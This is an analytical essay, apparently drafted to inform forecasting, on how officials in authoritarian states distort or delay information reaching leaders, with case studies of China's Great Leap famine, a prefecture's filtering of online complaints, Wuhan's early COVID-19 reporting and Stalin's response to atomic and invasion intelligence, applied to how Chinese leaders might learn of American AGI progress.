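In 1954 and 1956, when floods ruined harvests in several provinces, Beijing took less grain from the affected areas. In 1959 and 1960 it made no such reductions, even though provincial leaders were already selling more grain back to hungry villages. Li Xiannian, a vice-premier at the time, later said that local officials commonly drew on state granaries without telling Beijing. So some of the officials who had reported record harvests were probably also secretly trying to feed people who had gone hungry because of those reports.

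This test cannot distinguish a leader who doesn't know from one who knows and does nothing. Some historians think Mao was the second kind. Zhou (2016), in *Re-examining the History of the Great Famine in China through Documentary Evidence*, concludes from Chinese archives that the Leap's failure was "quickly evident and purposefully ignored". According to Frank Dikötter's *Mao's Great Leap to Famine*, Mao received many reports from the countryside, some handwritten, and still told a secret meeting in March 1959 to procure up to a third of the available grain. Dikötter also quotes him as saying at that meeting that it was better to let half the people die so that the other half could eat their fill, though other historians think he was speaking figuratively about cutting back industrial projects.

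The order fits either account. If Mao believed that the harvest was 375 million tons, he would have expected taking a third to leave 250 million, more than China had grown. If he knew that it was 200 million, he would have seen that collecting the same 125 million tons would leave only 75 million. Fan and colleagues reply that Mao would not have knowingly let millions of peasants die, because they were the party's base and he had studied how famines brought down dynasties. I find this less convincing than their evidence on grain, since other rulers have survived terrible famines. Most likely, Mao knew early on that officials were exaggerating and that people were hungry, but learned the scale of the problem much later than he could have.

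### Quotas that could not bend

The famine might have happened even if nobody had lied. In *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-61*, Meng, Qian and Yared (2010) note that in 1959 the regions that produced more food per person had higher death rates. They estimated that food production that year was almost three times what the population needed to subsist. The 2015 version of the paper makes the more modest claim that the food left in the countryside was enough, on average, to prevent a severe famine.

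Their explanation is that the government set quotas from past production and could not adjust them quickly when harvests fell everywhere at once. Suppose, with invented numbers, that everyone needs 150 kilograms of grain a year. A fertile province expects to grow 300 kilograms per person and owes the state 100. A poorer province expects 250 and owes 50, so both should keep 200. If both harvests fall by a fifth, the fertile province grows 240, hands over 100 and keeps 140, so people starve. The poorer one grows 200, hands over 50 and keeps 150, which is just enough.

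Fan and colleagues agree that the quotas were rigid but ask why they were rigid only in 1959 and 1960. After the Yangtze floods of 1954, the state cut procurement in Hubei province from 1.95 million tons to 1.5 million and sent grain in. They conclude that the state could adjust quotas when Beijing knew it had to. This is a good reply but not a full answer to Meng, Qian and Yared, who are concerned with a shock that hits the whole country. Helping one flooded province is much easier when the others have grain to spare.

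The two explanations call for different remedies. If officials lied, Beijing needed people who could safely tell it the truth, but if the quotas were simply slow to change, honest officials would not have been enough.

A third line of research concerns officials' careers. Kung and Chen (2011), in *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura*, compared provinces run by full members of the party's Central Committee with provinces run by alternate members, who ranked just below them and had more to gain from a promotion. Under alternate members, excess procurement was about 3% higher and the excess death rate was about 1.1 per thousand people higher. They calculated that political rank alone could explain about 17% of the excess death rate.

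These figures need some caution, because the editors of the *American Political Science Review* warned in an *Expression of Concern* (2023) that the article "may contain errors", including inaccurate descriptions of the models behind some estimates. A second study, *The Emperor Strikes Back* (Kung 2014), compared officials who ranked just above and just below the cutoff for full membership, who should otherwise have been similar, and again found that the alternates procured more. Near the cutoff the gap was about three times its usual size. But Kung also co-wrote the original study, so this is not a fully independent check. Both studies measure how much grain officials took, not what they reported, so they show that ambitious officials squeezed peasants harder, but we have to infer that they also exaggerated more.

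### Growth figures and night-time light

China continued to publish inflated production figures after Mao, and other countries publish them too. The economist Luis Martínez compared governments' reported economic growth with satellite measurements of light at night, which tends to increase as an economy grows and which a statistics office cannot edit. For the same increase in light, authoritarian governments reported more growth than democracies. He estimated that they overstate their yearly growth by roughly a third, so a dictatorship whose economy grew by 3% would announce about 4%.

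This is the broadest evidence that dictatorships produce inflated numbers, but it is weak evidence of what dictators believe. A ruler who tells his statisticians to add a percentage point to the growth rate misleads foreign lenders and his own public, but he knows the figure is false. If provincial officials added the point to win promotion, he may well believe it. Satellite measurements of light can't distinguish between the two cases.

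### The complaints that J Prefecture kept back

Online complaints should be harder to hide than a bad harvest, because anyone can read them. This is partly why the party has encouraged people to post them. Its propaganda departments collect and summarize them in reports to the level above.

In December 2014 an archive of emails from one such department appeared online. The department was in a prefecture (the level of government between a county and a province) in south central China. Pan and Chen (2018) give the prefecture the pseudonym "J. Prefecture" in *Concealing Corruption*. Between 2012 and 2014 the department produced 643 monitoring reports, which described 3,423 online complaints. It sent some of these reports to the province and circulated others only within the prefecture, so Pan and Chen could see which complaints it had noticed but decided not to pass on.

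They concentrated on January to November 2014, when the archive was fullest. Removing duplicates left 1,412 complaints, of which the department had sent 590 to the province. They read each one and recorded whether it accused the prefecture's own government or one of its counties of wrongdoing, such as embezzlement or violence. They also looked up where the prefecture's top leaders came from and had worked, and counted a county as connected if at least two of them had ties to it.

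| What the complaint alleged | Complaints | Sent to the province | Share sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongdoing by the prefecture | 78 | 17 | 22% |
| Wrongdoing by a connected county | 187 | 71 | 38% |
| Wrongdoing by an unconnected county | 136 | 68 | 50% |
| No wrongdoing by either (the remainder) | 1,011 | 434 | 43% |

The remainder includes complaints about pollution, schools and taxis. One resident wrote that a garbage station made a whole road stink. The department was about half as likely to pass on an accusation against its own bosses as one of these complaints. It was willing to report misconduct in counties where those bosses had no connections. For example, it told the province that a police chief in one county had tortured suspects, but not that officers in a better-connected county had beaten people in the street.

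Pan and Chen then tested whether the department had instead held back complaints because they were less important, less reliable or not the province's business. When they controlled for these possibilities, accusations against the prefecture were still 21 percentage points less likely to be passed up to the province, and accusations against connected counties were 11 points less likely than those against other counties. The first result is solid, but the second is significant only at the 10% level, which is weak for a sample of this size.

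The department also preferred positive material. The most positively worded complaints were 51 percentage points more likely to be reported upward than the most negative. Pan and Chen measured tone with software trained on Chinese film reviews, so I put little weight on the exact figure. But only 20 of the monitoring reports described public feeling as leaning negative, and all 20 qualified that judgment.

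The department behaved this way because the prefecture's leaders, not the province, decided whether the department's head would be promoted. The province judged the department partly by how many complaints it collected and how regularly it reported, and the department could meet both standards by sending many true but harmless complaints. This was safer than reporting a false harvest figure, which an inspector could disprove by weighing the grain, because every item in the department's reports was accurate.

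The complaints that the prefecture held back were also public. About 84% of all the complaints were on websites that the prefecture had no power to censor, and most were still online when Pan and Chen looked for them with a search engine. Provincial officials could have done the same, but they apparently relied on the prefecture to read the internet for them.

This evidence comes from one prefecture, and the archive contains only email, so the province may have learned more by telephone or in person. The leaders of J Prefecture also still had promotions to win, while provincial leaders already held a senior party rank. Pan and Chen argue that this made the prefecture keener to hide information than the province was to find it. They checked 54 other prefectures and found the same arrangement in 45, which suggests that J Prefecture was not unusual.

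### Threatening to tell the province

Citizens can also complain to an official's superiors. In *Sources of Authoritarian Responsiveness*, Chen, Pan and Xu tested whether county officials fear this. They posted a request for help on the official websites of 2,103 Chinese counties. It came from a fictitious man who had lost his job, had a sick mother and a son in school, and wanted a state allowance for the poor. They randomly assigned each county one of four versions. One contained only the request. Each of the others added a sentence in which the man said that he would have to report the problem to higher officials, that he and others in his situation would work out what they could do together, or that he was a long-standing and loyal party member.

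About 32% of counties answered the plain request. Adding a threat to tell higher officials raised this by 8 percentage points, and a hint of collective action raised it by 10. The rate was 4 points higher when the request professed party loyalty, but that difference could easily be chance.

So county officials do care what their superiors hear. When the man hinted at collective action, counties made 76% of their replies visible to the public, compared with 66% for the plain request and 64% when he threatened to tell their superiors. Chen and colleagues suggest that an official facing the threat to tell superiors wants to deal with the problem without spreading the bad news. If so, a channel to the province can make a county behave better while the province learns nothing, because the county has persuaded the man not to write. The experiment measured only replies, though, so it is unknown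 whether a real applicant would have received the allowance or gone on to complain.

### Whether the bypass channels work

The political scientist Martin Dimitrov is more optimistic about what communist regimes can learn. In studies of communist Bulgaria and of China, he describes citizens' complaints as a way for the party to measure public opinion and the quality of local government. The argument is that officials who monitor other officials can be bribed or intimidated, but a farmer whose land the county has seized has no reason to protect the county. Regimes that also have secret police, informants and internal journalism can compare several accounts of the same place.

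Pan and Chen cite research by Qin, Strömberg and Wu, who found that posts on the social network Weibo that named an official and mentioned corruption predicted later corruption charges against officials. This is evidence that Beijing reads the posts, though investigators could also have heard about the same officials in other ways. The central government has far more staff and computing power than a province, and it has been building a system to collect complaints directly from social media, but even that system was meant to reach only as far down as prefectures.

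I think these findings are compatible. A bypass channel seems to work when the sender has nothing to fear or is angry enough to send the information anyway, and when someone at the top bothers to read it. The complaints about J Prefecture met only the first condition, while Mao's bodyguards met both once he thought to ask them.

### From counties to foreign laboratories

Officials in these cases hid what implicated them or their patrons, and they more readily passed on bad news that implicated nobody. Since Chinese officials are not to blame for an American breakthrough, most of them would probably treat news of one more like the complaint about the garbage station than the one about embezzlement.

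Officials who promised that China would catch up are the exception, and they can influence people who promised nothing. Suppose a vice-minister has told Xi that a costly chip programme will let Chinese laboratories match American ones by 2028, and he also promoted the head of the institute where the analyst works. The analyst is then in the same position as the propaganda department. She can send up a long, accurate report on American models that leaves out the most important result.

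The harvest figures are a better guide to how the same officials would report on Chinese laboratories, whose success counts as the officials' own achievement. Xi might therefore receive a fairly accurate account of American progress but an inflated account of China's, and so underestimate the American lead.

Much of the information that officials pass on more readily can still be lost. J Prefecture's propaganda department passed on only 43% of the complaints that accused neither the prefecture nor its counties. The complaints that the province never heard about were public, so the fact that a good deal of the evidence on American AI is public doesn't do much to ensure that it reaches China's leaders.

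Ordinary citizens can't help much with estimates of American AGI progress because they don't see what happens inside American companies. The nearest equivalent to the angry farmer may be a Chinese engineer who uses American models every day and knows how they compare with her own company's. She has little reason to protect a ministry's reputation, but her employer may want a subsidy, and may also want the American models to sound more or less frightening.

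## Wuhan, December 2019 to January 2020

The complaints about J Prefecture had to pass through an office that answered to the people they embarrassed. China built one reporting system to avoid this problem. After SARS, a severe pneumonia that killed nearly 800 people in 2002 and 2003, the government set up a computer network through which hospitals could report infectious diseases straight to Beijing. The network was meant for emergencies like COVID-19, but for about three weeks it was almost no help.

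### The network built after SARS

Until the 1980s, counties mailed monthly infectious disease totals, which took 30 to 40 days to reach the health ministry, according to *Human Rabies in China, 1960-2014*. Computers later sped this up, but the figures still passed through every level of government, and during SARS local leaders were reluctant to share bad news. A 730 million yuan network that opened in 2004 lets the China Center for Disease Control and Prevention (China CDC) see a patient's details within hours of a hospital entering them. By 2014 the network covered 98% of health facilities at county level and above, according to *Appraisal of China's Response to the Outbreak of COVID-19*.

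The network worked best for the 39 diseases on its list. For new diseases, which were not on the list, the health ministry set up a separate procedure to report "pneumonia of unknown etiology", or unknown cause. Doctors had to rule out other explanations and wait three to five days to see whether the usual drugs worked. A committee of experts then normally had to approve the report.

According to *Lessons from an active surveillance pilot*, the government removed that last step during an outbreak of H7N9 bird flu in 2013 and let doctors report directly. They reported 1,118 cases in five weeks, compared with 1,016 in the previous ten years. Laboratories couldn't keep up, so the government restored the committees, and reports of a new disease again needed their approval to enter the bypass channel. The number of reports fell. An evaluation in 2007 had already found that doctors underused the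 procedure, so its weakness predated Xi Jinping's rule.

### The first alerts

The first patient in the official record fell ill on 8 December 2019, though doctors identified the case only in retrospect. On 12 December a trader from the city's Huanan Seafood Market went to a small hospital 200 metres away with a dry cough. He said seven or eight workers at the next stall had been running high fevers for days. Wu and Wang (2020) write in *失去的机会* ("A Lost Opportunity") that investigators paid little attention to doctors at small hospitals like this one.

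By 27 December several hospitals had reported unexplained pneumonia to local disease control centres, and a company in Guangzhou had found a new coronavirus in a sample from Wuhan Central Hospital. These dates come from *A chronology of the COVID-19 outbreak in Wuhan, China* (Oxford University Press, 2024), which draws on the political scientist Dali Yang's book *Wuhan*. On 29 December Zhang Jixian, a respiratory doctor, reported seven patients to the provincial and municipal health commissions. The first three were members of one family with no known connection to the market.

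On 30 December provincial and city investigators defined a case as a pneumonia patient who had been exposed to the market, or a family member of such a person. The Wuhan Municipal Health Commission sent hospitals urgent notices that asked them to report cases and demanded secrecy, but copies leaked online. That same day Ai Fen, head of the emergency department at Wuhan Central Hospital, received a patient's test report, circled the words "SARS coronavirus" in red and sent a photograph to a former classmate. Li Wenliang was among the doctors who forwarded it, and he warned his own classmates in an online group. Buckley and Myers (2020) reported in the *New York Times* that health officials summoned him in the middle of the night. Gao Fu, the head of China CDC, which ran the network, learned of the outbreak from leaks on social media late that evening.

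Gao sent a team to Wuhan, and on 31 December the city issued its first public statement, with Beijing's approval. The city reported 27 cases of viral pneumonia, said that investigators had found no obvious spread between people and no infected medical staff, and did not mention a coronavirus.

The next day, police announced that they had punished eight "rumormongers", and national television broadcast the news on 2 January. Ai said in Gong's interview, *发哨子的人* ("The One Who Handed Out the Whistle"), that her hospital's disciplinary office had given her an unprecedented rebuke. Censors removed the interview within three hours. More than 200 of the hospital's staff later caught the virus, according to Chinese press reports.

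### Two weeks without new cases

On 3 January doctors at Zhongnan Hospital found a SARS-like coronavirus in a family of three, none of whom had been to the market. On 5 January the city announced 59 cases and said there was no clear evidence of spread between people. The Associated Press' *China didn't warn public of likely pandemic for 6 key days* (2020) reports that China CDC's internal bulletins recorded no new cases from then until 17 January, although hundreds of patients were arriving at hospitals in Wuhan and elsewhere.

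The case definition explains much of the gap. The city closed the market on 1 January, so nobody could catch the virus there afterwards. Once the people already infected there had fallen ill, no new cases would fit the definition, however fast the virus was spreading elsewhere. On 11 January the health commission reported that investigators had found no new patients since 3 January, which made it seem that the outbreak was ending.

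*How an outbreak became a pandemic* (2021), by the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, reports that two later studies linked only 55% to 66% of early confirmed cases to the market. A definition that required a link would therefore have excluded between a third and almost half of them. The true share excluded may have been higher, because patients with no connection to the market were less likely to be tested. Those patients could also have shown that the virus was spreading between people, so excluding them removed evidence that the definition was too narrow.

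Other rules lowered the count further. Besides a positive test, a case required genetic sequencing of a sample in Beijing. Hospital staff had to consult their superiors before sending information higher. Managers at one leading hospital gave department heads the reporting criteria orally, according to an emergency doctor cited in Yang Hai (2020), *白皮手册与绿皮手册* ("The White Handbook and the Green Handbook"). The small hospital near the market found infected staff and inpatients in early January but did not report them, because they had no connection to the market.

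Some doctors reported cases anyway. On 9 January Zhongnan Hospital entered two patients in the national network, which confirmed receipt, but the cases then disappeared from the system. On 12 January the microbiologist Yuen Kwok-yung confirmed the virus in six members of a family of seven in Shenzhen, far from Wuhan. He said he told disease control centres at every level, including Beijing, but the national figures did not include these patients until 19 January.

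Xi knew about the outbreak by 7 January, when he set out "requirements" for handling it at a meeting of the Politburo Standing Committee, the party's highest body. The government has not published them. There is no public record of what Xi had heard by then about spread between people.

### From 14 to 23 January

On 13 January Thailand confirmed the first known case outside China, in a traveller from Wuhan. Chinese officials could not keep this case out of the figures. The next day Ma Xiaowei, head of the National Health Commission, held a confidential teleconference with provincial health officials. According to a memo that the Associated Press obtained, Ma called the outbreak the most severe challenge since SARS. The memo said that spread between people was "possible" and told every locality to prepare for a pandemic. The commission later confirmed that the Thai case had prompted the meeting.

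On 15 January China CDC privately declared its highest level of emergency, and the commission sent the provinces 63 pages of instructions marked not for public disclosure. Li Qun, the head of China CDC's emergency centre, had just taken charge of a group preparing plans for the emergency. The same day, he told state television that the risk of sustained spread between people was low.

Once officials started looking for cases, Wuhan's count rose by four on 17 January, 17 the next day and 136 the day after that. But the public did not know how worried the government was. The city held a banquet for tens of thousands of people, and millions began travelling for the Lunar New Year.

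The public silence ended on 20 January. It had lasted almost a week, during which more than 3,000 people caught the virus, according to the Associated Press. Zhong Nanshan, a respiratory specialist well known for his work on SARS, told television viewers that the virus spread between people and that 14 medical workers had caught it. Xi made his first public comments the same day. The government also added COVID-19 to the list of diseases for direct online reporting that day, according to *Insights from the comparisons of SARS-CoV and COVID-19 outbreaks*. On 22 January Xi approved closing off Wuhan and the rest of Hubei. The city announced its lockdown at about 2:30 the next morning, and about 500,000 people left before it took effect at 10 a.m.

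### Who held the news back

A *New York Times* investigation, reposted by Energy Bulletin, put most of the blame on local officials. It found that hospitals deferred to local health officials, who withheld cases from the national system because they disliked sharing bad news. These officials had much to lose, because Wuhan had just hosted the World Military Games and was trying to boost its economy, and the city and province were holding their annual political meetings in early January. China Leadership Monitor notes that the party's leadership also treated the failure as local and punished only local officials.

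China CDC could not easily overrule them. It has a relatively small staff in Beijing, and the disease control centre in each province, city and district answers to the local health commission. Yang explains in an interview (Peaple, *Dali Yang*, 2024) that this is why local authorities could block information about a disease even though Beijing had paid for a network to collect it. Good Authority points out that the investigators' report of 30 December described an infected family. If China CDC's experts had seen it, they would probably have realized sooner that the virus was spreading between people.

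Other evidence points to Beijing. On 1 January an official of the National Health Commission told the Wuhan Institute of Virology not to release any test results or data about the outbreak. A Shanghai laboratory sequenced the whole genome on 5 January and warned the commission that the virus was dangerous, but the government did not announce until 9 January that it had identified a new coronavirus. The missing patients from Shenzhen are also hard to blame on Wuhan. In the six days after the teleconference, national officials withheld from the public a warning they had already given to every province.

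Wuhan's mayor, Zhou Xianwang, said in late January that he could disclose information only after receiving authorization. He had an obvious reason to shift the blame, but his claim was plausible. Local officials were responsible for controlling the outbreak but needed permission to talk about it. By Yang's account, Xi later complained that authorities at every level always needed him to make the decision, though the party under Xi had issued documents requiring them to refer major cases upwards. In *武漢疫情揭示的制度問題* ("The Institutional Problems Revealed by the Wuhan Epidemic", 2020), the economist Chenggang Xu blames the concealment at both levels on extreme centralization.

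The Chinese government denies concealing anything. A foreign ministry spokesman, Zhao Lijian, called the allegations "groundless", and the National Health Commission said it had published information in an "open, transparent, responsible and timely manner". Wuhan did disclose the outbreak within two days of Zhang's report, and Chinese scientists published a genome by 11 January. This was much faster than in 2003. But the denial is hard to reconcile with the 63 pages of secret instructions, or with the order to the virology institute. Censors also removed several Chinese accounts of these weeks. *China News Weekly*'s timeline was removed within a day, according to the translators of *The Regret of Wuhan* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020).

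The independent international panel, which reported in 2021, was more cautious about blame. It praised doctors and laboratories in Wuhan for investigating the first patients quickly, but concluded that information about cases had not become available quickly enough. According to Medical Xpress' *World could have prevented COVID catastrophe* (2021), the panel said the early response to the outbreak "lacked urgency". It also blamed slow international procedures and governments elsewhere that ignored the warnings they received.

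Local concealment seems to best explain the first week, when Gao had to rely on social media, but it explains much less after 14 January. The Associated Press could not establish whether, in the days between, local officials had failed to report cases or national officials had failed to record them.

### What was uncertain and what was not

The scientists had good reasons to be unsure. According to leaked documents described in KSL NewsRadio's *The Wuhan files*, Hubei had an influenza outbreak in December with about 20 times as many cases as the year before, so coughs and fevers were common. Most of the known patients had a connection to the market, and SARS had also jumped to humans from animals. Hospitals in Wuhan had no standard test until 11 January. Some infected people never had symptoms.

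The narrow case definition was partly an attempt to deal with this uncertainty. According to Yang, leading experts feared that a broader definition would produce too many suspected cases to test during flu season. Their fear seems reasonable given the experience of 2013. A premature alarm can also damage health officials' credibility, as the epidemiologist Benjamin Cowling told the Associated Press.

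But people who are merely uncertain usually look for evidence that would settle the question. The experts would have learned a great deal by testing a few patients who had never been near the market and asking whom they had met, as Zhongnan's doctors had done by 3 January. Officials instead excluded such patients from the count, punished doctors who discussed the disease and avoided mentioning SARS in public, which Yang says was almost taboo. The uncertainty also decreased, while the public message barely changed. On 15 January the city conceded that "limited" spread between people could not be ruled out, but it still called the risk of sustained spread low.

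It is harder to say what individual experts believed. Wang Guangfa, who led the second team that Beijing sent to Wuhan, called the outbreak "preventable and controllable" on 11 January. In March he wrote that he had always suspected it could spread between people. He may have withheld his real opinion in January, or he may have been trying to protect his reputation in March. The evidence about 14 to 20 January is clearer, because we have both the private memo and the public statements. Officials still weren't certain that the virus spread between people, but they thought it likely enough to tell the whole health system to prepare for a pandemic.

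Not everyone thinks those six days were a serious failure. Ray Yip, who used to run the American CDC's office in China, said officials "may not have said the right thing, but they were doing the right thing".

### What the delay cost

The best-known estimate of the harm caused by delay comes from a simulation that Shengjie Lai and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2020. They used mobile phone data to model movement within and between Chinese cities, and how travel bans, social distancing, and finding and isolating the sick slowed the virus. They then changed the date on which these measures began. Starting a week earlier would have reduced the number of cases in China by 66% (The Japan Times, 2020), while starting a week later would have tripled it.

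The two results are consistent, since both imply that cases roughly tripled each week. If cases had also grown at that rate earlier, starting two weeks sooner would have prevented nearly nine cases in ten, and starting three weeks sooner even more. A separate model, in *Transmission dynamics and control measures of COVID-19 outbreak in China*, gave somewhat smaller benefits. The table counts back from the lockdown and shows what somebody in the system already knew on each date.

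| Measures start | What somebody in the system knew | Cases prevented, Lai and colleagues | Cases prevented, separate model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 January | Beijing had told provinces to prepare for a pandemic | 66% | 57% |
| 9 January | Zhongnan Hospital had found an infected family with no link to the market | nearly 90% (extrapolated) | about 80% (extrapolated) |
| 2 January | Zhang had reported a family cluster, and a laboratory had found a new coronavirus | over 90% (extrapolated) | 93% |

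The figures are rough. Johns Hopkins' *Effect of non-pharmaceutical interventions to contain COVID-19 in China*, an appraisal of Lai and colleagues' study, notes that they assumed infected people stopped spreading the virus once doctors detected them. It adds that their results imply that China detected over half of all infections, which may be a large overestimate.

The simulation also assumes that the whole package of measures came earlier, not just a warning. Only the figure for 16 January corresponds to something the national government could plausibly have done given what it already believed. Confining more than ten million people on 2 January, when the city had announced 27 cases, would have been an extraordinary decision for any government, and Yang agrees that nobody could have locked down the city immediately. He thinks an early mention of SARS would have been enough to make many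 people wear masks and take other precautions, because they remembered 2003. The simulation did not test this, so the harm caused by the silence itself is less certain than the percentages make it appear.

### A late report

The main reporting failure in Wuhan was delay. A laboratory had found the virus by 27 December, but Beijing did not order a nationwide search for cases until more than two weeks later, and the public learned only after 24 days that the virus spread between people. The official count was also too low. In one model, there were 28 times as many cases as officials reported in the early stage of the outbreak. A count that low did not require invented figures like those officials reported for the 1958 harvest.

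The delay ended in two steps, and both depended on people outside Wuhan's hierarchy. The Thai case led Beijing to act privately, and Zhong then told the public on television. The National Health Commission had sent Zhong to Wuhan, and state television broadcast what he said, so national leaders had by then decided to let the news out.

A restrictive definition could also hide American progress towards AGI. Suppose a ministry in Beijing counts an American advance only when a company releases a model that Chinese researchers can test. If the company then keeps its best systems for its own use, the ministry will record a slowdown when progress may be fastest, just as Wuhan's cases seemed to stop after the market closed. An analyst who notices this has the same problem as the doctors at Zhongnan Hospital, because her best evidence falls outside the category her superiors asked about.

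Chinese officials have less reason to hide an American breakthrough than Wuhan officials had to hide an outbreak, but an outside expert would find it harder to correct their reports. Zhong could go to Wuhan and count the infected medical workers, and his experience treating SARS gave him authority. A Chinese expert who believed that an American company was months from AGI would lack comparable evidence, and could not have earned authority from an earlier case of AGI because there has been none.

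## Stalin, the American atomic bomb and the German invasion

An American AGI project would be foreign, partly secret and possibly decisive, and Chinese officials could not inspect it. Joseph Stalin's government faced a similar project in the 1940s, when Britain and then the United States set out to build an atomic bomb. Soviet spies worked on the project and most of what they sent home was accurate, an advantage Beijing may lack. Even so, the Soviet Union did not begin an all-out effort to build its own bomb until two weeks after an American one destroyed Hiroshima.

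### What the spies sent

In 1938 scientists in Germany split the uranium atom, a process called fission that releases a great deal of energy. At first scientists thought a bomb might need tons of uranium. In 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, calculated that a few kilograms of enriched uranium would be enough. Enriched uranium contains far more uranium-235, the rare form that splits easily, than natural uranium does. A British government committee, code-named MAUD, checked their argument and reported in July 1941 that a bomb could be built in perhaps two or three years with about 25 pounds of enriched uranium.

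A spy in London confirmed to Moscow in September 1941 that Britain had decided to build a bomb, according to Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), a summary of the historian David Holloway's book of the same name. The MAUD report reached Moscow in October. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), Holloway says it came from John Cairncross, one of five Cambridge graduates who spied for the Soviet Union. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist on the British team, moved to Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, in 1944. He described the plutonium bomb in such detail that Soviet scientists copied its design for their first test in 1949.

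The Soviet leadership did nothing with the MAUD report. The German army was advancing on Moscow that October, and a weapon that was years away could not help stop it. The report had also gone to Lavrentiy Beria, who oversaw the secret police and intelligence, and he didn't trust it.

### Why Beria suspected a trick

The Cambridge spies sent such good material that Beria wondered whether it was a trap. A former KGB officer recalled that Beria also suspected the enemy of using the atomic reports to draw the Soviet Union into spending huge sums on work "which had no future". According to The Independent, Beria once warned an intelligence adviser that they would all end up "in the cellar" if the reports proved false.

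His suspicion had some basis, since intelligence services do feed each other false information. A calculation with invented numbers shows how it affects the weight of matching reports. Suppose Beria puts the chance of a serious British bomb project at 20%, and the chance that any given spy is a British plant at 50%. A genuine spy reports a project only if there is one, while a plant always reports one. After one such report, the probability of a real project should rise from 20% to 33%. If Beria thinks each spy's chance of being a plant is independent of the others', a second matching report raises the probability to 50% and a third to 67%. But if he thinks the British control either all of the spies or none of them, it stays at 33% however many more spies agree.

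Beria could have escaped this problem by checking the physics, since a false report would probably contain mistakes that an expert could find. Two Soviet physicists, Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton, had calculated in 1941 that a bomb would need about 10 kilograms of uranium-235, close to the MAUD committee's figure of 25 pounds (about 11 kilograms). The German invasion prevented them from publishing their result, but they were available to ask.

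When the Soviet government consulted scientists about a bomb in 1942, it kept the spies' reports secret from them, according to The New York Review of Books. Igor Kurchatov, the physicist who would lead the Soviet project, first read the MAUD report in October or November 1942, about a year after it had reached Moscow. He concluded that very good physicists had written it and that a bomb was much more feasible than Soviet scientists had thought.

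Historians disagree about how far Beria held the news back. The book review *David Holloway. Stalin and the Bomb* credits him with starting the atomic espionage and with first drawing Stalin's attention to the British and American plans, in early 1942. If that is right, the news took roughly three to six months to reach Stalin. History Today's *Radioactive Leak* adds that Beria lost some of his doubts as more material arrived from Cairncross and from a source on the British project, so he may have passed on reports that he only half believed.

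### Flerov and the missing papers

In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov, who had helped to discover that uranium atoms sometimes split spontaneously, was a lieutenant in the armed forces. He noticed that articles on nuclear subjects had disappeared from recent foreign scientific journals. Without any help from spies, he inferred that Western scientists were working on a nuclear weapon and had made their research secret. According to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров* ("The Russian Physicist Georgy Flerov Was Born in 1913"), he wrote to Stalin to recommend that the Soviet Union resume its own research and build a bomb.

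He was right. American physicists had agreed in 1940 to hold back their papers on fission. His inference was strong because fission had recently been one of the most exciting subjects in physics, and its researchers would not all have lost interest at once. The evidence was also hard to fake, since a deceiver would have had to persuade many scientists to stop publishing. Any official could have looked at the same journals, but it took a specialist to notice that the fission papers were missing.

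The letter's effect is less clear. Flerov had already put his case to leading members of the Academy of Sciences, who listened with interest but made no decision because many felt that wartime was the wrong moment. The government's science representative, Sergei Kaftanov, confirmed that he had received a letter from Flerov, but Stalin may never have read the one sent to him. Reports of German work on a bomb had also reached Stalin separately, so the government had several reasons to act that autumn.

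A Chinese analyst could look for similar gaps in what American AI companies publish. The evidence would be weaker, though, because a company may stop publishing just to keep its ideas from competitors.

### A project of a thousand people

On 28 September 1942 Stalin ordered the Academy of Sciences to report by April 1943 on whether a uranium bomb or uranium fuel was possible. The order, published in translation by the Wilson Center Digital Archive as *Decree No. 2352* (1942), called for a special laboratory and only enough uranium-235 for physics experiments. In February 1943 the government put Kurchatov in charge and extended the deadline to July, according to Military Review's *12535521 unread pages*. He was reluctant to take the job because he doubted a bomb could be ready in time for the war.

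The project remained small even after Kurchatov had read the intelligence. On 29 September 1944 he wrote to Beria that foreign countries had concentrated scientific and engineering power on uranium on a scale never before seen in the history of science, while the Soviet situation was "completely unsatisfactory". Kurchatov was blunt even though Beria was very dangerous, so by then the project was not being held back by a scientist telling his superiors what they wanted to hear.

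Beria took over the project at the end of 1944, and work sped up somewhat. But Holloway estimates that it employed about 1,000 people or fewer in early 1945. In May Kurchatov and Beria asked for another 400 people, including support staff, for the main laboratory. By 1951 the programme employed more than 600,000.

The spies also reported that the first American test would take place on 10 July 1945, using a plutonium bomb with an expected force of 5 kilotons. The Americans held it on 16 July, and the explosion was about four times as powerful as expected. Stalin probably received the spies' report just before he met Harry Truman, the American president, at Potsdam. When Truman told him about a new weapon of unusual destructive force, Stalin only nodded, according to his interpreter. Three Soviet officials who were present later recalled him saying, in effect, that the Soviet project would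 have to speed up.

Yet Stalin kept to his plan to attack Japan on 10 August, and brought the date forward by 48 hours only after Hiroshima. Part of his surprise may have come from a gap in the intelligence. According to *Carnegie Quarterly*, Fuchs reported that the Americans meant to use the bomb on Japan if the test succeeded, but Holloway said in 2018 that he had seen no document showing that Moscow knew this. On 20 August Stalin set up a special committee on the bomb, chaired by Beria, and made the bomb the state's highest priority. According to Kurchatov's notes of their meeting in January 1946, Stalin promised him all the help he needed and told him to work on "a Russian scale".

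### The warnings of a German attack

When the MAUD report arrived in October 1941, Soviet leaders had just seen how disastrous it could be to ignore intelligence. On 22 June, Germany had invaded with about three million soldiers and surprised the Red Army, despite months of warnings.

Some warnings came from Winston Churchill, whom Stalin suspected of trying to divide him from Hitler. On 17 April a Soviet intelligence officer in Prague, relying on a well-placed German, reported that Germany would attack in the second half of June, according to Gateway to Russia's *Did Stalin know Germany was going to attack the USSR?*. On 20 June a telegram from Sofia, listed in the Presidential Library's *June (before June 22)*, warned military intelligence of a possible clash on 21 or 22 June.

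Filipp Golikov, who ran military intelligence, knew a great deal about the German plan. On 20 March he sent Stalin a report setting out several versions of it. One had three army groups heading for Leningrad, Moscow and Kiev, which was close to the truth. But in his conclusions he wrote that Germany would most likely attack only after defeating Britain or making peace with it. He advised treating claims of an inevitable war that spring as disinformation from the British, or perhaps even from the Germans.

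Golikov either accepted Stalin's view or "at least pandered to it", in the words of the military history website Weapons and Warfare. He had reason to pander, because the secret police had shot at least three earlier heads of his service since 1938. His report resembles the analyst's one-word answer in the yes-man example, but it also included the evidence, so a reader who doubted his conclusion could have found the correct plan.

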